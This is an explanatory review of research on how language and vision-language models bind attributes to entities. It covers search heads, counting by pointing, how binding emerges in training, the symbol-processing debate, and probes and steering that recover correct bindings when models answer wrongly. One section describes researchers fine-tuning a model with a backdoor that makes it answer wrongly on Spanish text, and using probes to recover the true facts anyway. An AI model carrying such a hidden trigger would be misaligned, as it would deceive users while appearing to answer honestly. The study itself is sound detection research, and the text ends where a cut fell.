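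In a baseline test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B searched for one target among 50 objects in each image. About a third of the other objects shared the target's colour, a third shared its shape, and a third shared neither. The model directed most of its attention to the objects that shared a feature with the target, which is the kind of interference the binding account predicts.

They then examined Molmo-7B, an open model from 2024 that had learned to point during training. That training included no instructions about where the model should direct its attention. To see whether its attention followed the objects anyway, they calculated the centre of attention for every point it wrote:

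x̄ = Σ x·A(x, y) / Σ A(x, y)

Here A(x, y) is the attention to the patch at (x, y), and the sums include only patches that received more than 90% of the maximum attention. The same formula with y gives the vertical position. The centre of attention moved from object to object as the model counted, and it matched the written coordinates most closely in layer 19.

To test whether this attention determines the coordinates, the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another. The swap had the greatest effect in layer 19, due to a small set of heads that the researchers call search heads. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has similar heads. Blocking their attention to the image lowered the model's accuracy substantially, while blocking that of randomly chosen heads did not.

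These replacements also showed how Molmo keeps track of its count. Suppose that it would normally point to a row of objects in order, from the first to the last:

- If the second step receives the attention pattern for the fifth object, the model points to the fifth object and continues with the sixth. It never returns to the ones it skipped.
- If the fifth step receives the pattern for the second object, the model points to the second object again, but then continues with the fifth instead of recounting the third and fourth.
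- If the two patterns trade places, the model jumps ahead to the fifth object and continues from there. When it later points back to the second, it resumes from the farthest object it has already reached.

The model therefore seems to track how far it has got through the objects in a fixed order. This is simpler than marking each object as counted or not, but it works only if the model never skips one.

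### Does pointing remove the errors?

To test whether pointing improves accuracy, Haputhanthri and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer immediately and another to point first. They then tested both on images unlike those in training.

| Task | Training images | New test images | Immediate answer | Pointing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a coloured letter among 50 | One target in scenes that contain it | Up to 50 targets | Good with one target, but not with more | Good with one target or many |
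| Count coloured shapes | Up to 10 objects | 11 to 15 objects | Accuracy fell to 0% on larger counts | Remained accurate |
| Count objects in photos | 1 to 10 objects | 11 to 15 objects | Struggled, even with up to 10 | Better on larger counts, but also struggled with up to 10 |

The search task used 2,000 training scenes and tested new combinations of colour and shape. More targets should make the task easier, so the immediate-answer version's failure suggests that it had learned some regularity of the training images instead of how to search. The shape-counting task had 400 test images for each number of objects. Pointing still worked when the researchers changed how varied the shapes were between training and testing. The photo task had 21,699 training images. Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B showed similar trends.

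Neither version was trained on totals above 10, so the immediate-answer version may have scored 0% on larger counts only because it hadn't learned to give such answers. The pointing version numbers the objects as it goes, so it can take the total from the last item on its list.

The researchers tested whether the list alone explains the improvement. One variant kept the numbers and descriptions but replaced the coordinates with dots. Another wrote each object's description before its coordinates, and a third wrote only a row of dots before the answer. None did as well as the version that gave coordinates before descriptions. The immediate-answer version didn't match it either, even with a longer prompt. Extra text alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement. The model benefits from choosing a location before it names the features there, which is the same order in which position IDs work.

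After training to point, Qwen2.5-VL-7B also paid more attention to the target and much less to the distractors. Together with the accuracy results, this is good evidence that interference between objects caused many of the original search errors. The evidence is weaker for counting, because pointing would also help a model that had never confused any features but had estimated the total instead of counting each object.

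Low resolution can't be the main cause of errors that disappear when a model inspects the same image object by object, because the image encoder must have preserved enough detail for a correct answer. But training a model to inspect images this way requires examples with the correct coordinates for every object, and Haputhanthri and colleagues doubt that this will be practical for a wide range of tasks.

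### Where inspection does not help

Inspecting objects one at a time helps much less with the altered animals, logos and flags. When Vo and colleagues asked models to locate each item before counting, accuracy didn't improve significantly. A model may locate only the usual four legs on an animal that has more.

Models trained specifically to count, such as Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, averaged only 36% accuracy on the altered images, about twice the average of the five commercial models.

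As the reasoning models wrote more before answering, their accuracy rose to about 40% on some of the questions and then declined. When o4-mini could use tools to crop and enlarge the image, its accuracy rose only from 23.2% to 25.1%, partly because it used them on just 30% of the questions. It did better on the questions where it spent longer using the tools. Models still made some errors when they attended to the right part of the image.

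## How models learn to bind

A network in training might learn a general binding mechanism, such as giving an entity and its attribute the same tag whatever the words are. It might instead learn a shortcut that works only on examples like those in its training data. It is hard to determine which conditions lead to each outcome by studying pretrained language models, because their training data are huge and mixed. Most of the evidence comes from small networks that researchers train from scratch, varying the data or the architecture.

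### Varied data and binding IDs

Li and Webb trained networks on lists of arbitrary tokens, with new pairings each time. In words, a list might be "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the last word is the question and the right answer is "tall".

The test for binding IDs averages the residual stream at the last token separately over questions about the first entity-attribute pair and questions about the second. For a question about the first entity, it then subtracts the first average from the residual stream and adds the second. If the network looks up attributes by binding ID, it should now give the second entity's attribute. The flip rate is the share of answers that switch. The tested entities differ from those used to compute the averages, so a high flip rate means that the binding IDs don't depend on particular words.

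The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100% with all the larger vocabularies. If no token repeats within a list, five tokens allow only 240 different prompts, which a network could memorise.

The flip rate also fell from 100% to 44% when each token always played the same role in training, either entity or attribute. The shortcut this allows is less obvious, since knowing that "tall" is always an attribute doesn't reveal whether it belongs to Alice or Bob. Ordinary text is closer to this condition, because names rarely serve as attributes, yet large language models still develop binding IDs.

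The shortcut is easier to see in the paper's main task. The network reads three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new tokens, and has to complete the new group in the same pattern. If some tokens only ever appear as A, the network can identify the pattern by seeing one of them in third place, without comparing it with the other two. The flip rate here is the share of answers that switch to the other pattern when the network's codes for A and B are exchanged at the third token. It fell from 98% to almost zero as more tokens appeared in only one role, while accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near 100%.

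More tokens or more patterns had the opposite effect. These flip rates are from the point in training when accuracy reached 95%:

| Vocabulary | Number of patterns | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 2 | 0% |
| 100 tokens | 2 | 5% |
| 100 tokens | 10 | 95% |
| 500 tokens or more | 2 | Close to 100% |

With much longer training, the networks with small vocabularies also developed the general mechanism. A network with 0.5 million parameters instead of 86 million, and a vocabulary of only 50 tokens, had a flip rate of 96% by the time it became accurate. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the shortcut.

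### Binding without attention

Li and Webb also trained multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention and process the whole input at once. These reached a flip rate of 100% on the binding task, as the transformers did. They also reached 100% on the pattern task, but took about 40,000 training steps to become accurate, compared with 20,000 for a transformer. This is evidence against the view that a network needs attention to learn to bind.

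The challenge has limits. Every list had two pairs in the same five positions, so a perceptron could learn separate connections for each position, which wouldn't help with lists of unpredictable length. The intervention was also less precise in the perceptrons. They have no separate vector for each token, so on the pattern task the researchers had to change the entire hidden state. The researchers leave open how a perceptron implements the mechanism. They also caution that large models trained on mixed data may develop differently from the small networks they trained on controlled tasks.

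The tags record a place in the list, like the order IDs in pretrained models, so they are less abstract than the flip rate might suggest. The experiment used two lists that differ only in which pair comes first, "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" and "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice". The right answer is "friendly" in both. Patching certain attention heads at the last token from the first list into the second shifted the network towards "tall", the attribute in the second list's first pair. The tags work for new words, but the experiment didn't test them on longer lists.

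### From a shortcut to a general mechanism

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) follows a transformer through training as it moves from a shortcut to a general method. The model has 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, and was trained on 450,000 short programs. Each program has 16 lines that set a variable to a digit or to an earlier variable, and a final line naming the variable whose value the model must output.

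In a shortened example, the lines are k = 2, j = k, b = j and w = j, and the question is the value of w. The model has to follow the chain from w to j to k to 2 and ignore b. The longest chains had four steps. Training went through three phases:

1. In the first 800 steps, accuracy was about 12%. The model had learned that the answer is a digit, but not which one.
2. Between steps 1,200 and 14,000, accuracy rose to 56%. The model mostly gave the digit from the first line, or from the second if that line had one. This often works, because long chains tend to start early in the program and the researchers had deliberately included many long chains.
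3. From step 34,000 onwards, accuracy rose to 99% and eventually above 99.9%, regardless of where in the program the answer was.

To find the final mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of a chain and patched activations from the altered program into the original. In the example, layers 6 to 9 copy the 2 to the "k" in "j = k", and from there to the "j" in "w = j". The digit reaches the queried variable around layer 10, and heads in layer 11 pass it to the output.

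Each position along the chain holds a variable's name and its value in separate directions of the residual stream. Swapping only the value directions changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87% of the time. The residual stream thus works much like a computer's memory, with variable names as the addresses. This account is incomplete for four-step chains, where patching failed to trace the digit past the second line.

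Because attention can't look ahead, the model must copy values through these lines without using the last line, which names the variable to look up. The pretrained models in the swap experiments seemed to work out the answer only once the question appeared. Training on nothing but chains of assignments puts more pressure on a model to compute the values in advance.

The general mechanism didn't entirely replace the shortcut. When the answer is on the first line, the early layers of the trained model still send that digit straight to the last token, and patching it there changes the answer more than 80% of the time. When the shortcut would give the wrong digit, the general mechanism overrides it. So near-perfect accuracy doesn't show that a model always uses its general mechanism.

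### Why binding comes late

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer an explanation for the delay. Early in training, a model learns frequent surface patterns, such as where "=" and ";" appear in code, and its attention goes mostly to those symbols. That leaves little attention for the token that holds the right variable, which also weakens the signal that could correct the mistake. Training adjusts the attention score s of the right token according to the gradient of the loss L:

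∂L/∂s = A · (G − Ḡ)

Here A is the token's attention weight, G is how much the loss changes with that weight, and Ḡ is the weighted average of G over all tokens. With only one competing token, A is 0.27 if that token's score is higher by 1, and 0.0025 if it is higher by 6. The correction is about a hundred times weaker in the second case, other things being equal.

Zhao and Du tested this in a small transformer trained on synthetic code. Blocking the gradients from tokens such as "=" and ";", or removing those tokens from the data, made the model learn to track variables sooner. Adding noise to the gradients from variables delayed this learning. Removing frequent function words also sped up learning in a simple binding task in natural language.

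They then fine-tuned two pretrained models to fill in missing variables in code, and rewarded eight attention heads for attending to where the program defines the variable. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Python rose from 33.5% to 36.2% with this reward, and to 34.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rose from 89.0% to 90.9% with the reward, and to 89.3% without it. These small but consistent gains show that directing attention to the definition helps, but they don't show that competition from surface patterns had held these models back in their original training.

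### How training on images changes retrieval from text

A mechanism that works for new words can still fail on longer lists. *Seeing to Generalize* trained a 12-layer transformer on descriptions such as "red circle and green triangle", followed by a list that assigns item A to the circle and item B to the triangle. The model had to output the item that goes with red. It was always right with up to eight shapes, as in training, but its accuracy averaged 37.2% on longer lists. Patching showed that it relied almost entirely on positional retrieval.

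The researchers continued training with pictures of the shapes instead of descriptions, and later mixed text back in. Although no training example had more than eight shapes, accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%, averaged over 12 runs with different image encoders and starting points. The model now retrieved items mainly by their content, as in lexical retrieval. Probes also recovered a shape's colour from the model's activations at the word for the shape much better than before, so the model had begun to store colour and shape together.

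According to the paper, matching the first object with the first item no longer works because objects in a picture have no fixed order. This is compatible with position IDs, since a model can join an object's colour and shape by its location in the picture rather than its place in a list.

Images also take up many tokens, so the model might have improved just because its inputs were longer. A control experiment tested this by placing filler tokens, which the model could not attend to, between the pairs in the text.

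| Training | Accuracy on longer lists |
|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% |
| Text with filler | 57.5% |
| Text and images | 69.5% |
| Text and images, with filler | 83.6% |

Filler alone gave almost two-thirds of the improvement that images did, so longer and less regular inputs probably account for a good part of the effect. But the model trained with filler still relied mainly on position, unlike the models trained on images.

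The researchers also compared three generations of pretrained Qwen models with their vision-language versions on text-only inputs. The table gives the ratio of content-based to positional retrieval in the layer where patching had the most effect.

| | Language model | Vision-language version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

The ratio rises each time, though only slightly in the two older generations. On a retrieval task in text, Qwen3-8B scored 62.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0%. These are their developer's released models, so other differences in training may have contributed.

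### Do these mechanisms amount to symbol processing?

Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could bind by implementing a symbol system. Researchers now disagree about whether trained networks do this, partly because they use "symbolic" in different senses. Li and Webb use it for tags that work with any words, even though the tags record a position in the list. *Seeing to Generalize* uses it for retrieval by content rather than by position.

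A common test is whether a model can apply a rule to symbols it has never seen in that role. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) formalizes this test by training networks on one set of symbols and testing them on another.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, make the most detailed case that a large model processes symbols. They gave Llama-3-70B two examples of ABA or ABB made from random tokens, followed by an unfinished third. The model completed 95% of them correctly, and the researchers traced how:

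1. Heads in early layers compare the tokens within each example and mark the last one as an A or a B.
2. Heads in middle layers use these marks to predict whether an A or a B should come next.
3. Heads in later layers find the token with that role in the unfinished example and output it.

Yang and colleagues tried to separate roles from tokens by using pairs of prompts in which the examples end with the same token in different roles. Patching the early or middle heads from one prompt into the other pushed the model towards the answer that fits the first prompt's pattern. When they disabled the most important heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling the least important heads in the same layers had a similar effect only when almost every head in the model was off.

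*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for Smolensky's tensor products. The researchers fitted a tensor-product equation to models' internal vectors, binding each word to its role, such as "adjective of the subject". They then used the equation to edit the internal state of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For instance, they could move "clever" to the object in "The clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model behaved as if the input had been "The doctor helped the clever lawyer". Such edits worked about 90% of the time on average.

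In almost all the models and tasks tested, the equation also worked for combinations of word and role that were missing from the data used to fit it. That would hardly be possible if a model had an unrelated code for every combination. However, several other ways of binding vectors fit the same equation, so the result doesn't show that models use tensor products specifically.

Neither paper concludes that the models are exact symbol systems. The heads that Yang and colleagues found still carry some information about the particular tokens. McCoy and colleagues cite the 10% of edits that failed and argue that networks only approximate symbol systems. The imprecise order IDs in long lists fit this view, since a conventional program doesn't confuse the tenth entry of a list with the eleventh.

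People can combine familiar ideas into new ones, and psychologists have long taken this as evidence that human thought uses symbols. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that this behaviour is no longer good evidence that the mind works with symbols internally, because neural networks can now do much the same. The paper still argues that symbols are useful for describing the problems that minds and networks solve, partly because networks learn these abilities from the products of symbolic systems, such as language and computer code.

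The strongest objection is that none of this answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's original question. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) point out that the question was why anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", not whether a network can behave systematically. In a symbol system, this follows from how the system builds its representations, but a network has to learn it and may learn only part of it.

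Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this with a small transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented in 2023 as an answer to the challenge. It learns invented words from a few examples, where one word might mean a red disc and another "repeat three times". Goodale and Mascarenhas gave it 100 new instructions and varied which word stood for which colour. It got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 wrong under every assignment. On one instruction, its accuracy was 62% when the word it had to generalise to meant green and 16% when it meant yellow. It had trained on rules that produce two to eight discs, and it couldn't learn rules that produce one disc or nine.

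That network is tiny and has one narrow skill, so its mistakes are weak evidence about how reliable large language models are. Goodale and Mascarenhas also didn't examine the mechanisms described by Yang and colleagues and by Li and Webb. According to Griffiths and colleagues, people aren't perfectly systematic either, because their knowledge of the world can distort their judgement of whether an argument is logically valid.

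Varied training data can explain why many networks bind systematically, but the architecture does not guarantee that a given network will. In Li and Webb's experiments, the same architecture developed a general mechanism when the training data were varied and relied on a shortcut when they were not.

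## Correct bindings inside models that answer wrongly

When a text puts Bob in Thailand but a model places him in France, the model may never have formed the right binding, or it may have formed it and then given an answer that doesn't match. The output is the same in both cases. If the binding never formed, the model has to be given the information again, perhaps in clearer wording, but if it did form, the model only has to use it. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) gives that name to wrong answers that occur while a probe can still read the right binding from the model's internal state.

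Researchers can draw a rougher version of this distinction from outputs alone. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) samples five extra answers to each factual question and separates out the wrong answers for which at least one sample is correct. A correct sample shows that the model can produce the answer, but not that it knows the fact.

### Reading statements from activations

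Feng and colleagues built "propositional probes" to recover whole statements, such as "Alice lives in France", from the activations of Tulu-2-13b. The method has two steps:

1. Separate linear probes for names, countries, occupations and foods examine the vector at every token. Each probe gives one value from a fixed list, such as "France", or reports that none is present.
2. For every country, occupation or food it finds, the method uses the binding subspace to measure how strongly that token is bound to each name. It then attaches the item to the name with the strongest match.

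The researchers trained the probes on passages from a fixed template. Each passage gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people. They then tested the probes on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from such facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact directly.

The score for both methods is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of correctly recovered statements by the number of distinct statements in the recovered and true sets combined. A probe that swaps the two people's countries and gets the other four statements right scores 4/8, or 0.5.

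| Passages | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template, with a misleading instruction | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, with a misleading instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, with a misleading instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, model with a backdoor | 0.00 | 0.68 |

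The misleading instruction was "Always answer the opposite." To create the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer questions wrongly when the text was in Spanish. In both cases, the probes recovered far more of the facts than the model's answers did. The probes depended on the binding subspace, since replacing it with a random one lowered their score on the template passages from 0.99 to 0.33.

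A model can therefore answer wrongly while its activations still contain the right bindings. But the researchers caused these wrong answers deliberately, so the results don't show how often ordinary mistakes happen this way. In normal conditions, asking the model worked at least as well as probing it. On the short stories, asking recovered all six statements 93% of the time, compared with 55% for probing.

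In a third test, the passages stated the genders of two people with different occupations. Both the answers and the probes were less accurate when a person's gender went against the stereotype for the job, but the probes' accuracy fell less. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias affects both how the model binds and how it answers. A monitor that reads bindings would miss errors that begin with a wrong binding.

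The probes also make mistakes. When a passage introduced Alice and Bob and then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former", the probes got both countries right only 44% of the time, compared with 25% for independent guesses. In most of the failures, they attached both countries to the same person. Requiring a different person for each country raised accuracy to 76%.

### Ordinary errors in 16 models

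Ravulapalli and colleagues studied naturally occurring errors. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight one-word tasks, followed by 64 random tokens and a question of the form "The task for X is:". The pairs were new in every prompt, so the model couldn't have learned them in training. An answer counted as correct if the right task scored highest among the experiment's 25 task words.

The 16 open models had 0.4 to 14 billion parameters and came out between 2021 and 2024. For each one, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the right task from the residual stream at the last token of the question. They trained the probe on 200 prompts, chose the layer using another 200 and tested the probe on a final 200, because choosing the layer on the test prompts would have inflated the results. They ran everything with three random seeds.

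On the prompts that a model answered wrongly, the probe beat the baseline of 0.125, which is what guessing among the eight tasks would give, by 0.196 on average (95% confidence interval 0.101 to 0.296). This average covers 14 models, because the two most accurate ones made too few errors to measure. Results varied widely, as these seven models show:

| Model | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the probe when the model is wrong |
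|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 69% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 28% |
| OPT-1.3B | 54% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 27% | 14% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26% | 64% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 23% | 34% |
| Pythia-410M | 11% | 8% |

The average is about 0.32, so the probe failed on about two-thirds of the errors. There, the model may have lacked the right binding or encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't decode. Some of the probe's successes will be correct by chance, so the average shows that the right binding can sometimes be decoded when the model answers wrongly, but it doesn't identify the individual errors where this is true.

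This probe reads the end of the question, where the model should already have looked up the task, whereas the propositional probes read names and attributes where they appear in the passage. A model that stored the pair correctly but failed to look it up would probably not count as a legible failure under this probe.

### Changing only the queried entity

A probe could do well by detecting which tasks are in the prompt, or which came last, without decoding any pairing. To rule this out, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list fixed and asked about each of its eight entities in turn. A probe that relied only on the words present or their order in the list would give the same answer every time and be right once in eight. The actual probes beat that level by 0.371 on average, and beat it in all of the 16 models except Pythia-410M.

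This control mixes questions the model answers correctly with questions it gets wrong. But in Pythia-1.4B, the probe followed the queried entity 71% of the time, while the model answered only 26% of questions correctly in the main test. The probe must therefore have followed the queried entity in many cases where the model's answer was wrong.

A second, separately written implementation repeated the main test on eight models, using four pairs and no random tokens. When the models answered wrongly, the probes were still right 47% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Four of the models also received the control, which changed the queried entity. The probe then gave the new entity's task 73% to 87% of the time and the old entity's task 10% to 13% of the time.

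### Detecting errors from disagreement

If the probe is often right when the model is wrong, a disagreement between them is a warning sign. Ravulapalli and colleagues gave each answer a score:

score = +p if the probe and the model agree; −p if they disagree

where p is the probe's confidence in its own reading. If the probe is 90% confident, the score is 0.9 when the model gives the same task and −0.9 when it gives another.

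AUROC measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the average gain in AUROC over three methods that need no probe.

| Compared with | Gain in AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence (the gap between its top two scores) | 0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 |
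| How often 16 sampled answers agree | 0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 |
| The entropy of the model's probabilities | 0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 |

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible tasks. It detects these errors about as well as the disagreement score and requires only the output probabilities, so there is little reason to build a probe just for detection. The probe's confidence alone gave almost no gain over the model's own confidence (0.003), because a probe can be confident and right when the model is wrong.

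The disagreement score also depends on how well the probe works. The score beat the model's confidence by 0.269 in Pythia-1.4B but did worse by 0.048 in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. In tests on six models, the probe was not retrained for prompts with new words, new filler text or a different amount of interference. The score still beat confidence in all six models when only one of these changed, but it lost its advantage in one model when two changed together.

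### Steering towards the probe's reading

Unlike entropy, the probe also suggests a different answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues used this to try to correct the model. For each task word, they averaged the residual stream over training prompts where that word was the right answer. Where the probe and the model disagreed, they changed the vector h at the last token of the question:

new h = h + 0.5 · ‖h‖ · (μ_probe − μ_answer) / ‖μ_probe − μ_answer‖

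Here μ_probe is the average for the task the probe read, μ_answer is the average for the task the model gave, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The later layers then ran as usual. The method doesn't require knowing the right answer, and it changes nothing when the probe and the model agree.

This experiment used six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like filler. The last column gives an upper limit, which the researchers found by replacing the probe's reading with the right answer.

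| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected with the right target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 93% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 79% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 89% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 64% | 94% |
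| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 86% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 94% | 100% |

Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 0.168 on average (95% confidence interval 0.066 to 0.280). Random directions of the same length corrected only 2% to 18% of the wrong answers. The method also made some right answers wrong, including more than a third of Qwen2.5-1.5B's right answers. In the two models that were already accurate, the gains and losses nearly cancelled.

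Steering is more useful as a causal test than as a repair, because anyone who has the probe could use its reading as the answer. The test shows that changing the vector in this direction changes the output, but not that the model normally uses this direction or that steering restores the link between the noun and its task. The averages represent task words, so adding one may just make the model more likely to output that word.

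DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B hardly responded to steering, even with the right target, but writing the probe's reading into the prompt before the question raised its accuracy from 28% to 69% in a separate test with eight pairs. The average gain across six models was 20.5 percentage points. Inserting a wrong task in the same format lowered accuracy, so the content of the added text mattered, not just its presence. However, adding the probe's reading lowered OLMo-2-7B-Instruct's accuracy by about 5 points, from 94%.

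### Where the method finds little

The probes did poorly when a later instruction replaced a binding, or when a binding held only inside a stated region of the text. On wrong answers in Pythia-1.4B, their accuracy was 0.307 for replaced bindings and 0.284 for regional ones, which the paper describes as near chance. Telling the model that later instructions override earlier ones didn't help. The model's accuracy was 22% with the rule and 25% without it.

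*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, found a similar limit when probing models on the task of tracking objects in boxes. The probes recovered the boxes' initial contents with 54% to 87% accuracy, but the contents after the changes with at most 29%. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that models don't seem to keep an updated record of the boxes.

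Steering also worked less well without adjustments for each model. In the second implementation, which fixed in advance where to make the change, steering corrected at most 19% of the errors in four models outside the Pythia family, each with under 2 billion parameters. Even with the right target, it corrected only 13% to 38% of them.

Every answer in these experiments was a single token. The method requires access to the model's activations, and probes can lose accuracy when the model is trained further. When one model was trained further on code, the accuracy of a probe trained on the original version fell from 86% to 71%, while new probes trained at each stage fell only to 79%. Most importantly, the models were small and often wrong. Qwen2.5-14B, a stronger model, made only about four errors in 200 prompts, too few to tell whether probes can find the correct binding when strong models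 make their rare mistakes.

### Where the answer goes wrong

A legible failure can occur even when the model keeps the binding between its internal state and its output, as an example from Ravulapalli and Chadha shows. Suppose a model always gives answer A a score of 0, and gives answer B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always outputs A, so it is wrong whenever B is right, but anyone who sees B's score can work out the right answer.

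One experiment tested this in Pythia-1.4B with two decoders, one trained on the final-layer vector and the other on the output scores. On 193 prompts that the model answered wrongly, the decoders identified the right task 14% and 18% of the time, which is not a clear difference. Guessing among the six tasks in each prompt would be right 17% of the time, so neither decoder recovered much information, and the test provides little evidence about where the information goes.

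The follow-up also found that legible failures made up a growing share of Pythia-1.4B's errors during training. Early in training, the model gave 330 wrong answers to 400 prompts, and the probe was right on 75 of them (23%). At the end of training, the model gave 272 wrong answers, and the probe was right on 225 of them (83%). The model's own accuracy improved much less than this share did.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, looked for the parts of the model responsible for wrong answers. Their prompts assign a value to each of two keys, then add long filler text and a question about one key. They separated errors in which the model chose the wrong value from those in which its output wasn't a possible value. When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong value, a probe of its final layer found the right one 74% of the time with 256 tokens of filler after each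 key, and 39% with 512.

The paper compares these figures with 2%, the chance of guessing correctly among about 50 possible values. But a probe that detected the two assigned values without knowing which entity each belonged to would be right about half the time, so only the 74% is good evidence of a correct binding. When the researchers patched in activations from prompts that the model answered correctly, attention in late layers tended to restore the right answer, while the MLPs in those layers, which process each position separately, tended to push the model away from it.

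With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered none of 400 prompts correctly. Restating the bindings every 128 tokens raised that to 399. The researchers supplied the correct bindings, so this shows that the model can answer when the information is nearby, not that it can correct itself.

Information can also be available for one purpose but not another. A language model can copy a character's trait to the next character's tokens without using that copy to answer questions about the first character. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call information "inert" for a task when it plays no causal role in the response. They gave models long sequences of words that followed paths through a hidden grid. The words' vectors came to reflect the grid's layout, but the models had trouble using it in a later task. The models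 did much better when the prompt stated the coordinates. Leading commercial models that reason in writing succeeded more often, but not reliably.

### Why other errors resist correction

Several studies have found that probes can detect errors that steering can't correct. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven models of up to 7 billion parameters to predict wrong answers to trivia questions. Steering along the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones corrected no errors at any of six strengths.

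*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in written solutions to maths problems. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.95, but steering raised accuracy by at most 3 points. Blending the model's vectors equally with those from a correct solution reduced accuracy from 65% to zero.

In these studies, the probe predicts only whether the answer is wrong, so steering along its single direction can't supply the right answer, such as the capital of Thailand. The binding probe picks one of a few tasks in the prompt, so steering has a specific target for each question. This difference probably explains much of the contrast, but Ravulapalli and colleagues didn't repeat the other studies' tasks. Roy and colleagues also changed only one layer at one position, so a different intervention might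 have worked.

A clinical study falls between these results. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B to identify urgent cases among 400 patient descriptions. The model detected 65 of the 144 urgent cases, while a probe separated urgent from non-urgent cases with an AUROC of 0.98. The best steering method corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had detected. Another method, which changed individual features found by a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into simpler components), had no effect.

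That probe's score may overstate how much information about the patients the model encoded. One doctor wrote 200 of the 400 descriptions for the study, and 132 of those were urgent. The other 200 were real patient messages, of which only 12 were urgent. A probe that only distinguished the two sources would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. Some of the gap between the probe's performance and that of the model's answers may therefore reflect differences in writing style, which steering could not turn into correct medical judgements.

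## What binding errors mean for following structured instructions

Most experiments on binding test whether a model can report a pairing, such as which city Bob lives in, but following a structured instruction requires the model to act on one. "Write section 2 in French" pairs a language with a section, and "Send invoices over 500 to Maria" pairs a recipient with certain invoices. If models sometimes place Bob in the wrong city, they may also write the wrong section in French.

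The argument has four steps:

1. A structured instruction ties each rule to a target.
2. To follow it, a model has to bind each rule to its target and use that binding when it acts.
3. Binding weakens when lists are long, items are similar, facts share a word or facts change.
4. Models should therefore sometimes apply the right rule to the wrong target.

### Which instructions depend on binding

Only some instructions have a target that a model could confuse with another. "Use no commas" applies to the whole reply, so a model that uses a comma hasn't attached the rule to the wrong target. Many tests of instruction following use rules like this, so we can learn little about binding from their scores.

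A rule that names a section doesn't always require binding. If a prompt lists its rules in the same order as the sections, a model can apply the first rule to the first section and ignore the section names. Other instructions require several bindings. To follow "send invoices over 500 to Maria", a model has to bind each amount to its invoice, the condition "over 500" to the action of sending, and that action to Maria. If it sends her an invoice for 300, any of these bindings may have failed, or the model may have compared the numbers incorrectly.

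Correct bindings don't guarantee obedience either. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, split the probability of a violation into two parts:

P(violation) = r · e₁ + (1 − r) · e₀

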